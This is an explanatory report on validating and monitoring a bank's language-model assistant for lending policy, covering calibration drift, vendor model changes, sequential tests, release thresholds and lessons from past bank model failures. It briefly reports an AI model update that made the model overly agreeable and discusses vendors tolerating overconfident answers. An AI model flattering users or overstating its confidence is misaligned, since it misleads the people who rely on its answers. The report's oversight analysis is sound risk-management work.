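More seriously, the PSI covers only the questions. If the vendor replaces the model and officers ask the same mix of questions, the PSI is zero, even if accuracy on answers given with 90% confidence has dropped to 60%. A new lending rule or a reorganised manual would not change it either.

The bank can partly fill this gap by calculating a second index on the stated confidences. If the shares of answers at 95%, 80% and 60% move from 60/30/10 to 75/20/5, the index is 0.11, and the bank has a warning before anyone has graded an answer. But if a new model uses the three levels as often as the old one and is wrong more often, this index is also zero, and the bank can find the problem only by grading answers.

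### How long a fall in accuracy takes to detect

Suppose the specialist grades 50 randomly chosen answers a week from those given at 90% confidence. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the bank needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

graded answers. With $p_0$ at 90%, this gives:

| Accuracy after the change | Graded answers needed | Time at 50 a week |
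|---|---|---|
| 87% | 670 | 13 weeks |
| 85% | 250 | 5 weeks |
| 80% | 70 | 7 working days |
| 70% | 20 | 2 working days |

Monitoring at this pace works for collapses in accuracy but is slow to detect moderate declines. If officers receive 1,000 answers a week at this confidence, a fall in accuracy to 85% produces about 250 extra wrong answers in the five weeks it takes to detect. The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster as in the earlier audit example, the bank would need to check nearly 1,700 answers, which would take about eight months.

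### Vendor releases and retirements

Some vendors release new models almost as fast as a bank can detect a five-point fall. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists earliest retirement dates that are a year after each release. Those dates imply that the company released five versions of Opus between February 5 and September 22, 2026, about eight weeks apart. A bank that adopted every version would need more than half of each version's time in service to detect such a fall.

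The bank can skip model versions, but it cannot keep one indefinitely because providers retire them. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. However, it gave only three months for GPT-4.1.

| Model | Date of version | Retirement | Notice |
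|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 3 months |

A bank that validated Opus 4.1 on the day of its release and followed the annual review schedule in the 2011 guidance would have begun its first review on the day the model was retired. Two months is barely enough time to test a replacement, because one specialist would need about six weeks to do the 250 hours of grading required to check two kinds of question at three confidence levels.

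Banks that rent a model through a cloud company may face different upgrade and retirement dates than banks that rent it directly from the developer. Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of some GPT-4o deployments starting March 9, 2026, three weeks before it retired them, according to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* from the tracking service Change Radar.

There is little published evidence on how calibration changes between versions of a commercial model, but even a better-calibrated version can make the assistant's adjusted confidence less accurate. If the new version is perfectly calibrated, the old recalibration layer lowers an accurate 75% to 67%, and the specialist receives answers that did not need checking. The bank should therefore remove or refit the layer whenever the model changes.

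### Changes without a new version

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to get worse answers, although the company had not announced a new version. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in the systems that run the models. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a compiler fault, could remove the most probable token from consideration, and the same prompt might work once and fail the next.

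The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5. After a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. The fault ended on September 4, according to Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025). The share also depended on where customers rented the model, and it never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip and tries to keep the results equivalent, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

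A bank's audit would almost certainly have missed this fault. If misrouted answers were right 70% of the time instead of 90%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower overall accuracy by 0.16 percentage points, and the bank would need to grade more than 200,000 answers to detect the drop. Even if 16% of requests had been misrouted throughout, the bank would have needed about 12 weeks to detect the drop, longer than the one month the fault lasted.

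Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. User complaints were an important signal. Officers' complaints are a poor way to estimate accuracy, but a sudden rise in them is a good reason to investigate.

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported a similar decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three product changes. The company lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4, introduced a bug on March 26 that kept deleting earlier reasoning from some sessions, and added an instruction on April 16 to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with that instruction, but one test in a broader set later showed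 a 3% drop. Anthropic reversed or fixed all three changes by April 20.

These changes did not affect customers who used the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API), as a bank with its own assistant probably would. But the bank sets the assistant's reasoning effort and writes its instructions, so it could make the same mistakes. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the effort setting changed the Brier score of models in the GPT-5 family, so the bank should treat the setting as part of what it validated.

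According to InfoQ (2026), one user, Stella Laurenzo, found signs of the decline in her own records. She analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account did not confirm all her claims. A bank would need to keep logs to attempt a similar analysis.

OpenAI has had similar episodes. According to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025), the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after three days because it had made the model too agreeable. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) records about 11 hours of intermittently incomplete or malformed answers in August 2026. A weekly audit of 50 answers would have sampled perhaps ten from that period. These accounts show that a model's performance can change under the same name, but none includes the confidence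 estimates needed to tell how much its calibration changed.

### Pinned versions

The simplest protection is to request a specific version of the model instead of whichever is newest. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. Some shorter names for older models point to the latest version instead, so the bank has to check which kind its software uses.

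Pinning a model version keeps the model itself from changing, but Anthropic can still change the request router, the safety classifiers and the software that samples tokens. It warns that these changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. The 2025 faults affected pinned models. Officers' questions and the lending manual can also change while the model is pinned, and pinning ends when the vendor retires the version.

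### A fixed question set

After any change, the bank can rerun questions to which it already knows the answers:

1. The specialist selects 500 questions across many passages of the manual and records the correct answers.
2. The bank runs them through the whole assistant, including the search tool and instructions, and stores the answers and confidences.
3. It reruns them after every known change, and every week in case there was a change it did not know about.
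4. It compares accuracy, calibration and AUROC with the stored results, question by question.

This can take hours instead of weeks, but the results vary even if nothing has changed. Some vendors used to let customers set the "temperature" to zero, which made the software always choose the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, but Anthropic removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its API. Even without random draws, a server may add the same numbers in a different order, depending on the hardware and which other requests it is processing. The rounding then differs slightly, which can change the choice between two almost equally probable tokens.

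Suppose the assistant always gets the same 400 of the 500 questions right and has a 50% chance on each of the other 100. Its average accuracy is 90%, and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. A three-point drop could therefore be chance, but a five-point drop is unlikely to be. If the bank asks every question five times in each round, the standard deviation falls to 0.6 points.

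The test set does not cover new kinds of question, and its answer key becomes wrong when lending policy changes. It can also miss a fault that affects only some servers. If developers keep adjusting the instructions until the 500 answers look good, the results will overstate accuracy on other questions, so the bank should keep some questions from them. It should also store the set on its own systems, since OpenAI has scheduled its hosted evaluation tool to close on November 30, 2026.

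### Tests that allow repeated looks

A bank that runs a separate test every week, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A sequential test controls the overall risk of a false alarm across repeated checks.

One version starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every graded answer. It compares the probability of the result if accuracy is 85% with its probability if accuracy is 90%. A right answer multiplies the score by 0.85/0.90, or 0.944, and a wrong one by 0.15/0.10, or 1.5. If accuracy is still 90%, the average multiplier is

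$$0.9 \times 0.944 + 0.1 \times 1.5 = 1,$$

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, however often the bank looks. The bank can therefore raise an alarm at 20 with a lifetime false-alarm risk of 5%. If accuracy is 85% from the start, the alarm comes after about 260 answers on average. If it is 70%, about 40 answers are enough.

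The test reacts slowly after the assistant has performed well for a long time. After 20 good weeks, the score will typically be around 0.00002, and a fall to 85% would take more than 20 further weeks to detect. The bank can avoid this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1, but it then loses the lifetime guarantee and should expect a false alarm once or twice a year.

Like the earlier tests, this one assumes that errors are independent. Eight wrong answers in a row about one misread passage would raise the score from 1 to 26. The bank would want to know about that passage, but would be wrong to conclude that the whole assistant had deteriorated.

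### Revalidation triggers

The bank can also list events that require new testing, such as a new model version, changed instructions, a new edition of the manual, access for another department, a PSI above 0.25 or a sequential alarm. The amount of testing should depend on the event. Small edits to the manual are too frequent for a full validation each time, so rerunning the fixed questions is enough. A new model version needs a new sample of graded answers at each confidence level.

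Triggers work only for events that somebody records. They would not cover an unannounced change to the vendor's servers, or officers who reword questions until the confidence passes 70%. To catch the rewording, the bank could search its logs for near-identical questions that the same officer asked within a few minutes.

### Corrections that update themselves

The bank might refit the recalibration layer automatically each month on the latest grades. According to KPMG (2023), the UK's PRA expects firms with models that recalibrate themselves to assess the sum of these changes over a long enough period to tell whether they need to intervene. The Risk.net article *BoE model risk rule may drive real-time monitoring of AI* reports that banks have to rerun performance tests on such models, which could lead to much more intensive monitoring.

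The emphasis on the sum is sensible. Suppose the layer's slope, $b$, falls by 0.02 a month from 0.68 because the raw confidence is becoming less informative. Each refit lowers the corrected figure for a raw 95% by a percentage point or less, which nobody would investigate. After a year, the slope is 0.44 and the corrected figure has fallen from 88% to 78%. A raw 80% now becomes 64% instead of 72%, so those answers go to the specialist, whose workload rises from 100 to 400 of every 1,000 answers. The layer could pass every monthly calibration test that year, so the bank also has to track accuracy, AUROC and the size of the total correction.

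### Should monitoring replace validation?

Joseph Breeden (2025) argues in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* that continuous monitoring has to become the main control for generative AI. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion because he runs Deep Future Analytics, whose services include AI monitoring.

He starts from the premise that validation assumes a stable model. A language model, he says, responds to new inputs and changing contexts and keeps learning, so one that passes every check today may behave differently in a few weeks. Validation before deployment therefore gives only a temporary guarantee. He still considers it necessary but wants to give it lower priority.

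The claim about learning is wrong for a pinned model, whose weights do not change as people use it. The rest of the argument partly holds because the questions, documents and servers change. But Breeden accepts that traditional validation suits systems that retrieve passages from a fixed collection, such as the policy assistant, better than it suits general language models.

Slow detection is a strong reason not to rely on monitoring alone. If the assistant is wrong too often from its first day, validation can prevent the harm, while monitoring 50 answers a week may take five weeks to detect the problem. Validation also supplies the baseline for later comparisons and, as Citi's Sharma argues in *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, identifies the weaknesses other controls have to cover.

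Sharma calls human review "the single most important control" for risks such as hallucination. Breeden is much more doubtful, because people who watch for rare errors become less attentive. He cites a 1984 review of vigilance research in air traffic control, industrial inspection and military surveillance. He says it found that detection declines over time, especially under a heavy workload. He also cites studies in which airport screeners missed rare targets and inspectors of nuclear weapons parts found fewer defects as defects became rarer. His sources on excessive trust in automation are weaker, an article about healthcare and a newspaper report on driver assistance.

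The vigilance studies, as Breeden describes them, mostly concern people scanning for a signal or a visible defect. A specialist who compares one answer with one page of the manual does a different task and can take breaks between answers. Errors are not rare in this work either. In the worked example, 44% of the answers at 60% confidence are wrong, and in an audit of well-calibrated answers at 90% confidence, one in ten is wrong. The concern about vigilance applies better to loan officers, who see mostly correct answers all day, and will apply more to the specialist if the assistant improves until only one answer in 100 is wrong.

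Inattention would also distort the bank's figures. If the specialist overlooks a third of the wrong answers, an assistant that is right 85% of the time appears to be right 90% of the time. The bank can measure this by mixing in answers it knows to be wrong and counting how many the specialist catches.

Breeden proposes having a second language model screen the answers. People first write specific statements that should be true of an acceptable answer, and the second model checks a sample of answers against each statement. Questionable answers go to a person. To check facts, the model compares each stated term with the bank's records. Breeden thinks specific statements prevent the shared biases that arise when one model evaluates another's output using a vague question, such as whether a message is ethical.

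This should help the specialist stay attentive. Breeden gives no error rates for his method, but suppose that 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that the second model flags eight of them along with 5% of the right ones. The specialist then reviews about 58 answers, of which 14% are wrong, compared with 1% of all answers. The bank would still have to audit a random sample of the unflagged answers, because the filter misses two errors here, and a similar filter could miss many more if it picks the wrong rule for the applicant, as the assistant might.

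His advice on fallback plans is easier to accept. He expects managers to keep a malfunctioning system running if they have nothing to replace it with, so he wants banks to set shutdown limits in advance and keep an alternative ready. If staff had to answer the policy assistant's 100,000 questions a year at ten minutes each, the bank would need about eight full-time specialists, and it could not find them at short notice. It could instead leave the search tool running and show officers the relevant passages of the manual, without a generated answer or a percentage.

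## Disclosing limitations and allowing for error

Some of the policy assistant's answers will be wrong, however closely a bank monitors it. The bank can tell officers what the assistant does badly, stop them from using it for some questions, or adjust its output to be more cautious. Banks already do all three with their older models.

### Warnings, restrictions and overlays

Suppose a bank developed a model to predict loan defaults using data from salaried borrowers. In the model's documentation, the bank can warn loan officers that nobody has tested it on the self-employed. A use restriction goes further, for example by blocking the lending software from scoring self-employed applicants. With an overlay, the bank keeps using the model but adjusts its output by hand. If energy prices have jumped since the bank collected its data, a credit committee might add one percentage point to the default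 probability of every restaurant until the developers refit the model.

The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies mentions warnings and limits on use as safeguards for a model that a bank has not finished validating. It also mentions overlays but doesn't explain how to size them.

An overlay or a software restriction works even if the officer has never read the documentation, but a warning works only if the officer notices it, believes it and has a better alternative to following the model.

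### The European margin of conservatism

EU rules are much more specific about the size of a cautious shift. The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes detailed guidelines for EU banks, and the EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment defaulted exposures* set out a method for default estimates. (PD is the probability of default, and LGD is the share of a loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults.)

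The bank first lists every deficiency that biases an estimate or makes it more uncertain. It then corrects the biases as far as it can, which may raise or lower the figure. The result is the "best estimate". Finally, it adds a margin of conservatism for the uncertainty that remains, in three categories:

- Category A covers deficiencies in data and methods, such as missing default dates or outdated ratings.
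- Category B covers changes that the data do not yet reflect, such as looser lending standards, a new legal environment or a different mix of borrowers.
- Category C covers general estimation error, which exists even if the data and method are sound.

Suppose a bank's records show a default rate of 2.0%, but an old computer system failed to record some defaults. The bank corrects the figure to 2.2%. It adds 0.1 points because the correction is uncertain (A), 0.2 points because it has since relaxed its lending standards (B), and 0.2 points for sampling error (C), which is about one standard error with 5,000 observations. The final estimate is 2.7%.

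Adding the three margins is cautious, because if the three sources of error were independent, they would combine to √(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.3 points instead of 0.5. The EBA also requires category C to be greater than zero and does not allow A or B to be negative, so the margin can never lower a default estimate.

The EBA expects a bank to plan how to fix the deficiencies, so that it doesn't just add a margin and leave the faulty data alone. Once they are fixed, A and B can shrink and eventually disappear. The EBA also warns against adjustments so large that they distort the estimates. The method takes a lot of work, and a discussion paper by the EBA (2026) considers a simplified approach to the margin.

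### What is a cautious answer?

When calculating capital, a bank can allow for error cautiously by raising its estimate of default probability. The policy assistant's text can't be adjusted in the same way because there is no generally cautious direction in which to change it. Suppose there is uncertainty in the assistant's answer about whether a self-employed applicant needs two or three years of trading history. Answering "three years" may lead an officer to reject an eligible applicant, while "two years" may lead to a loan that the policy forbids. Adding "please check with your manager" makes the answer sound more careful but doesn't make the stated rule any more likely to be correct.

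The bank can make the confidence estimate more cautious by lowering it, which sends more answers to the specialist. Lowering the estimate is cautious only if low confidence leads to a check. If an officer reads "60% confident that the applicant qualifies" as a reason to turn the applicant down, lowering the number does harm.

The EBA's three categories carry over fairly well to language models. An unreliable model grader would belong in category A, a new edition of the lending manual in B, and the limited number of graded answers in C. The order of the steps carries over too, and the bank has to correct the bias before it adds a margin. In the worked example, the assistant's answers at 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. Subtracting a five-point margin from the raw figure gives 90%, which is still too high.

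Even a small margin for error can greatly increase the specialist's workload. Subtracting one standard error from the middle group's corrected 72% takes it below the 70% review threshold, so the specialist reviews 400 of every 1,000 answers instead of 100.

The analogy is weakest for Category B. A lender that relaxes its standards can look at how defaults responded to earlier changes, but a bank whose vendor replaces the model has no comparable history. Calibration can differ greatly even between models from the same vendor, so a margin wide enough to cover every plausible replacement would send nearly everything to the specialist. It would be simpler to restrict the assistant's use until the bank has graded enough answers from the new model.

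The bank should probably apply the margin when it routes answers, but leave it out of the percentage that officers see. An officer who learns that "85%" means 90% will start to adjust the figures mentally, and auditors would find the displayed figures underconfident. The EBA's method also keeps the margin separate from the estimate, since banks report the margin for each category separately.

### The release rule

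The 70% threshold has so far been arbitrary, but the bank can derive one from the cost of a review and the cost of an error.

Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is right, $r$ the cost of having the specialist review it, and $L$ the loss if an error reaches the officer. Releasing the answer has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$, and reviewing it costs $r$. The bank should therefore release the answer only if

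$$(1-p)L < r, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 1 - \frac{r}{L}.$$

Ten minutes of a specialist's time costs $5 at $30 an hour. If one error in ten changes a lending decision, and each changed decision costs the bank $500 on average, then $L$ is $50 and the threshold is 90%. If each changed decision instead costs $2,000, or 1% of a $200,000 loan, then $L$ is $200 and the threshold is 97.5%.

| Loss from an uncaught error | Threshold | With a five-point margin | With the chance of error raised by half |
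|---|---|---|---|
| $16.67 | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| $50 | 90% | 95% | 93.3% |
| $200 | 97.5% | Nothing released | 98.3% |

By using a 70% threshold, the bank implicitly assumed that an uncaught error cost about $17. If an error costs $50, then for every 1,000 answers the bank pays $500 for 100 reviews and loses $7,800 from 156 errors, a total of $8,300. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost $5,000. Raising the threshold to 90% without correcting the assistant's overconfidence would cost $5,600, because the 600 answers at "95%" would still go straight to officers, with 72 errors among them. Once the bank corrects the 95% to 88%, every answer falls below the 90% threshold and goes to review.

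At a loss of $200, a five-point margin would require a confidence of 102.5%, so the assistant could not give even an answer that was certain to be right. The problem is that the margin is a fixed number of points. Five points is disproportionate when added to a 2% probability of default or a 2% chance that an assistant errs. Increasing the estimated chance of error by half avoids this problem, although the choice of one half is still arbitrary.

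The margin can instead depend on the amount of evidence, as in category C. Suppose a group of answers is right 98% of the time and the threshold is 97.5%. The bank needs about 2,100 independent graded answers, or 350 hours of the specialist's time, for the group to pass with a margin of 1.645 standard errors. When errors are costly, the bank may not be able to collect enough evidence to release anything, even if the assistant is accurate enough.

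### Assumptions behind the rule

The rule assumes that $p$ is the true probability for the kind of question at hand. It also assumes that every error costs the same and that the specialist has time for every review and catches every error. If the specialist catches only a share $d$ of errors, a review prevents less harm and the threshold becomes

$$p > 1 - \frac{r}{dL}.$$

With $d$ at two-thirds and $L$ at $50, the threshold falls from 90% to 85%. Worse reviewers lead a bank to release more answers because each review prevents less harm for the same $5. A bank in this position should probably improve the reviews before it lowers the threshold.

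The harm from an error also varies with the question. A wrong answer about a $5,000 overdraft matters less than one about a $2 million property loan, so the bank could set different thresholds by loan size, or show only the relevant passages of the manual for the largest loans. This fits the main principle of the examiner framework, in which the OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow, with tighter restrictions on autonomy and more direct human oversight for the most serious uses.

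Another assumption is that losses simply add up. If the assistant misstates one rule to 200 officers, the bank may have to compensate customers and explain itself to its supervisor, which could cost more than 200 separate mistakes.

This last point affects whether the bank needs a margin at all. Suppose it estimates that a group of answers is right 92% of the time, but the true figure is equally likely to be 87% or 97%. If $L$ is $50, releasing an answer costs an average of $6.50 at 87% and $1.50 at 97%. The average of the two is $4, the same as at a known 92%, and less than the $5 review. A bank that cares only about average cost should therefore ignore this uncertainty and release the answers. If 30,000 answers a year fall into the group, a margin that sends them all to the specialist costs an extra $30,000 a year.

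One reason to accept this is that the bad case would affect all 30,000 answers at once, and a bank may prefer a small certain loss to a larger possible one. Another is that a bank with many groups will tend to release those whose accuracy it has overestimated by chance, so the released answers will be somewhat less accurate than expected. A supervisor has a further reason to insist on margins for default models, because other people bear part of the loss if a bank with too little capital fails. That reason is much weaker for an assistant that answers policy questions.

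### Could a vendor's disclosure supply the threshold?

Grading hundreds of answers is expensive, so a bank might hope to take the probability from the vendor's documents. *AI System Disclosures*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, describes several kinds of these documents. A datasheet covers a model's training data, including how the developers collected it and what uses they recommend for it. A model card covers the model's performance, its intended uses, and unintended uses that the developer can predict. System cards are a related kind of disclosure.

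A card might give an error rate, a calibration error or a calibration chart. None would be enough to set the threshold.

An error rate is an average, but the release rule uses the probability that answers in each group are right. Suppose a vendor truthfully reports that its model gets 93% of answers right. With a threshold of 90%, the bank might release everything. But out of 1,000 answers, 800 could be right 99% of the time and the other 200 only 69% of the time. Releasing all 1,000 would cost $3,500 in errors at $50 each. Reviewing the weaker 200 would reduce the total cost to $1,400. A published hallucination rate has the same problem, and it also depends on how often the model abstains.

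An ECE of 0.07 does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, so the bank would not know whether to raise or lower its threshold.

A calibration chart is the most useful of these, because the bank can use it to find the stated confidence at which accuracy passes 90%. However, the chart only shows calibration on the vendor's test questions, and Afrin and Shihab found that calibration often fails to carry over to a new subject. A chart could help a bank choose which model to test first, but the bank would still have to set its threshold from its own graded answers.

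A bank's validation report covers the bank's own use of the model. A good report on the policy assistant would give the share of correct answers at each confidence level, separately for look-up and interpretation questions, along with the sample sizes and the version of every component. An officer or manager could then see, for example, that answers given with 90% confidence are correct 97% of the time for one kind of question and 70% of the time for the other.

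Banks may also soon have a standard label for data. In March 2026, the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry group, released a paper on "data nutrition labeling" that it wrote with PNC, a US bank. According to ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026), the paper recommends a structured way to evaluate the quality of data for AI in finance, and a companion video shows how to apply the label. By September the idea was beginning to catch on, according to Crosman (2026), in *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?*

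| Document | What it describes | Use in setting a release threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Validation report | One use, tested on the bank's own cases | Sufficient, if it gives accuracy by confidence level and question type |
| Model or system card | A vendor's model, tested on the vendor's questions | Helps choose a model to test |
| Data label | The quality and sources of data | None directly |

A data label describes what goes into a system, so it cannot show how often the answers are right. It could still help the bank find deficiencies that belong in category A. For example, if a label for the lending manual showed that the section on farm loans was three years old, the bank would have a reason to withhold answers about those loans until someone updated the section.

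### How people respond to expressions of confidence

Even an accurate disclosure helps only if people act on it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge from a language model's wording whether its answers are right. They recruited 301 people in the US online and showed each of them 40 questions with a model's answers. GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered short trivia questions. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's own probability, which the researchers had calculated from its tokens.

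In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' usual explanations. Their estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well.

| Model | AUROC of the model's probability | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may explain some of this overestimate. The researchers selected them to cover all levels of model confidence about equally, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to better answers would look overconfident on such a set. The poor AUROC is harder to explain this way, because it depends only on how people ranked the answers.

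In the second experiment, 179 other participants saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in three lengths. Their confidence in the answers closely followed the wording and also rose with length. They trusted GPT-3.5's long explanations (median 115 words) more than its short ones (median 34 words), but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

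A long, assured answer from the policy assistant may therefore persuade an officer even if the screen shows 72% confidence. The bank could instruct the model to keep its answers short and match its tone to the confidence estimate, but it should rerun its fixed questions afterwards, since a similar instruction from Anthropic reduced the quality of Claude Code.

### Does a disclosed limitation change decisions?

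Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's real confidence. Participants had seen each wording regardless of how confident the model was, so the researchers kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated than in the first experiment and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

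The participants' decisions did not improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also chose their own answer after reading the model's, and in the matched subset they were right no more often. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

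This is good evidence that knowing an answer is doubtful does not help someone who has no better source. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects. A loan officer can check the manual or ask the specialist, so an accurate warning should be more useful at the bank. But the study does not show that officers would do so when a customer is waiting.

The experiment also differs from the bank's situation in other ways. Participants saw confidence expressed in words rather than percentages, and the models are several generations old. The researchers matched wording to confidence after the fact, so nobody used a system whose warnings were consistently reliable. People who used such a system might learn to pay more attention to its warnings.

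A more basic problem with general disclaimers is that they don't help officers decide which answers to check. "The assistant can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so it has an AUROC of 0.5, like the assistant that always says 80%. In the worked example, 156 of the 900 answers that go straight to officers are wrong. If officers respond to the disclaimer by checking 300 of the 900 at random, they will find about 52 errors. If they instead check the 300 answers with 80% confidence, they will find 84. The disclaimer may still be useful as a legal notice.

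The bank should therefore rely on routing and software restrictions for its most costly errors, and treat warnings as an addition whose effect it has to measure. It could randomly choose which officers see the percentage, and log how often they open the cited page of the manual when confidence is between 70% and 80%. To detect a rise in that rate from 20% to 30% with the usual error rates, it would need about 290 independent answers in each group. But officers have habits, so answers handled by the same officer are not independent. If each officer contributes 20 answers with a correlation of 0.3, the bank needs about 1,900 answers per group, from nearly 100 officers. Officers may also open the page and still miss the error, so the bank could plant wrong answers in a training session to see how many they catch when they do look.

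## How well model risk management has worked in banks

The case for applying model risk management to language models depends on it having reduced errors in banks, and the evidence for that is mixed. Some banks lost heavily on models that had passed review, and many internal estimates were wrong in the direction that saved the bank money. The errors that reviews prevented are harder to study, because a model that reviewers reject causes no losses to measure.

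### A new value-at-risk model at JPMorgan

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. Its chief investment office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, made the trades. The bank published a report on the losses in January 2013, and a US Senate subcommittee published one in March.

In January 2012, the office was breaching value-at-risk limits. At the end of the month it switched to a new model, and its value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate inquiry. The new model ended the breach without the office cutting its positions, which roughly tripled over the quarter. In May, as losses mounted, the bank went back to the old model.

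The new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One contained a faulty formula that lowered the value at risk, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) recounts from the bank's report. The formula divided the change in a default rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved every relative change. If the rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, for example, the spreadsheet gave an increase of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The bank could not say exactly how much this reduced the value at risk.

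On paper, JPMorgan had most of the controls in the 2011 guidance, then nine months old. A separate group reviewed models before use, and the bank set risk limits and back-tested its estimates. But the reviewers approved the Chief Investment Office's new model after very little back-testing, and the bank found some evidence that they had rushed because the office was pressing for the new figures. An employee who ran the model reported to the person who had built it, which made it awkward to report faults. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), JPMorgan called the office's judgment, execution and escalation of problems "poor" and said that scrutiny had not kept up.

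The policy assistant could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the specialist has a backlog, and the assistant's developers introduce a new recalibration layer that halves the number of answers below the 70% threshold. The new layer may be better, or it may contain a mistake. For example, with a temperature of 1.47, multiplying the log-odds by the temperature, rather than dividing, would turn a raw 95% into 98.7% instead of the correct 88%. The bank can catch this by running the old and new layers on the same marked answers before it switches. It should be especially careful when a change relieves a bottleneck, because everyone involved will want to believe the new figures.

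### Default estimates that reduced capital

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied 45 German banks that adopted new capital rules from 2007. Under these rules, a bank with an approved model needed less capital for a loan if it estimated a lower probability of default. Banks moved their loan portfolios to the new rules in stages, as supervisors approved the models. For several years, two banks lending to the same company could therefore both be estimating its probability of default, while only one bank's estimate affected how much capital that bank needed.

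Banks' estimates of default risk for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when the estimates affected how much capital the banks needed. Interest rates on the loans with lower estimates were similar or higher, which suggests the banks knew about risk that their estimates left out. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for loans under the new rules. The bias was worst where banks gained most from a low estimate, such as at banks that were short of capital.

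Supervisors had examined and approved these models, and the banks had to validate them every year, but the bias still appeared in every year until the data ended in 2012. One likely reason is that validators had too few defaults to detect it. The median estimated default probability was 0.38%. If the true probability was 0.51%, a third higher, a validator would need about 16,000 independent borrowers to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference. The researchers could see the bias because they compared several banks' estimates for the same company, which a validator inside one bank cannot do.

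Behn and colleagues found that risk estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new rules. But banks underestimated risk more for loans made after the reform than for those made just before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and one point in 2010. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve their results on it, and do not accuse the banks of fraud.

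A bank could bias the policy assistant's confidence just as innocently. Suppose the recalibration layer gives answers in the middle group a 72% chance of being right, but they are right only 69% of the time. The developers have the specialist mark five separate samples of 300 answers, then find a plausible reason to prefer the sample with the best result. On average, the best of five samples will show about 72% of answers to be right, so the group isn't reviewed, even though the specialist marked every answer correctly.

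The developers would have a financial reason to prefer that sample. At $5 a review and 100,000 questions a year, releasing this group of answers without review saves $150,000 of the specialist's time. At $50 an error, the wrong answers cost about $465,000, but the lending department bears that loss. The bank should therefore have someone whose budget does not depend on the choice select the sampling and fitting method before anyone sees the results.

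A vendor also gains if users trust its model, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust answers that sound confident. This gives vendors a reason to tolerate overconfidence, but it is not evidence that any vendor deliberately inflates confidence. The incentive is less precise than the German banks' was, because a vendor does not know each customer's review threshold.

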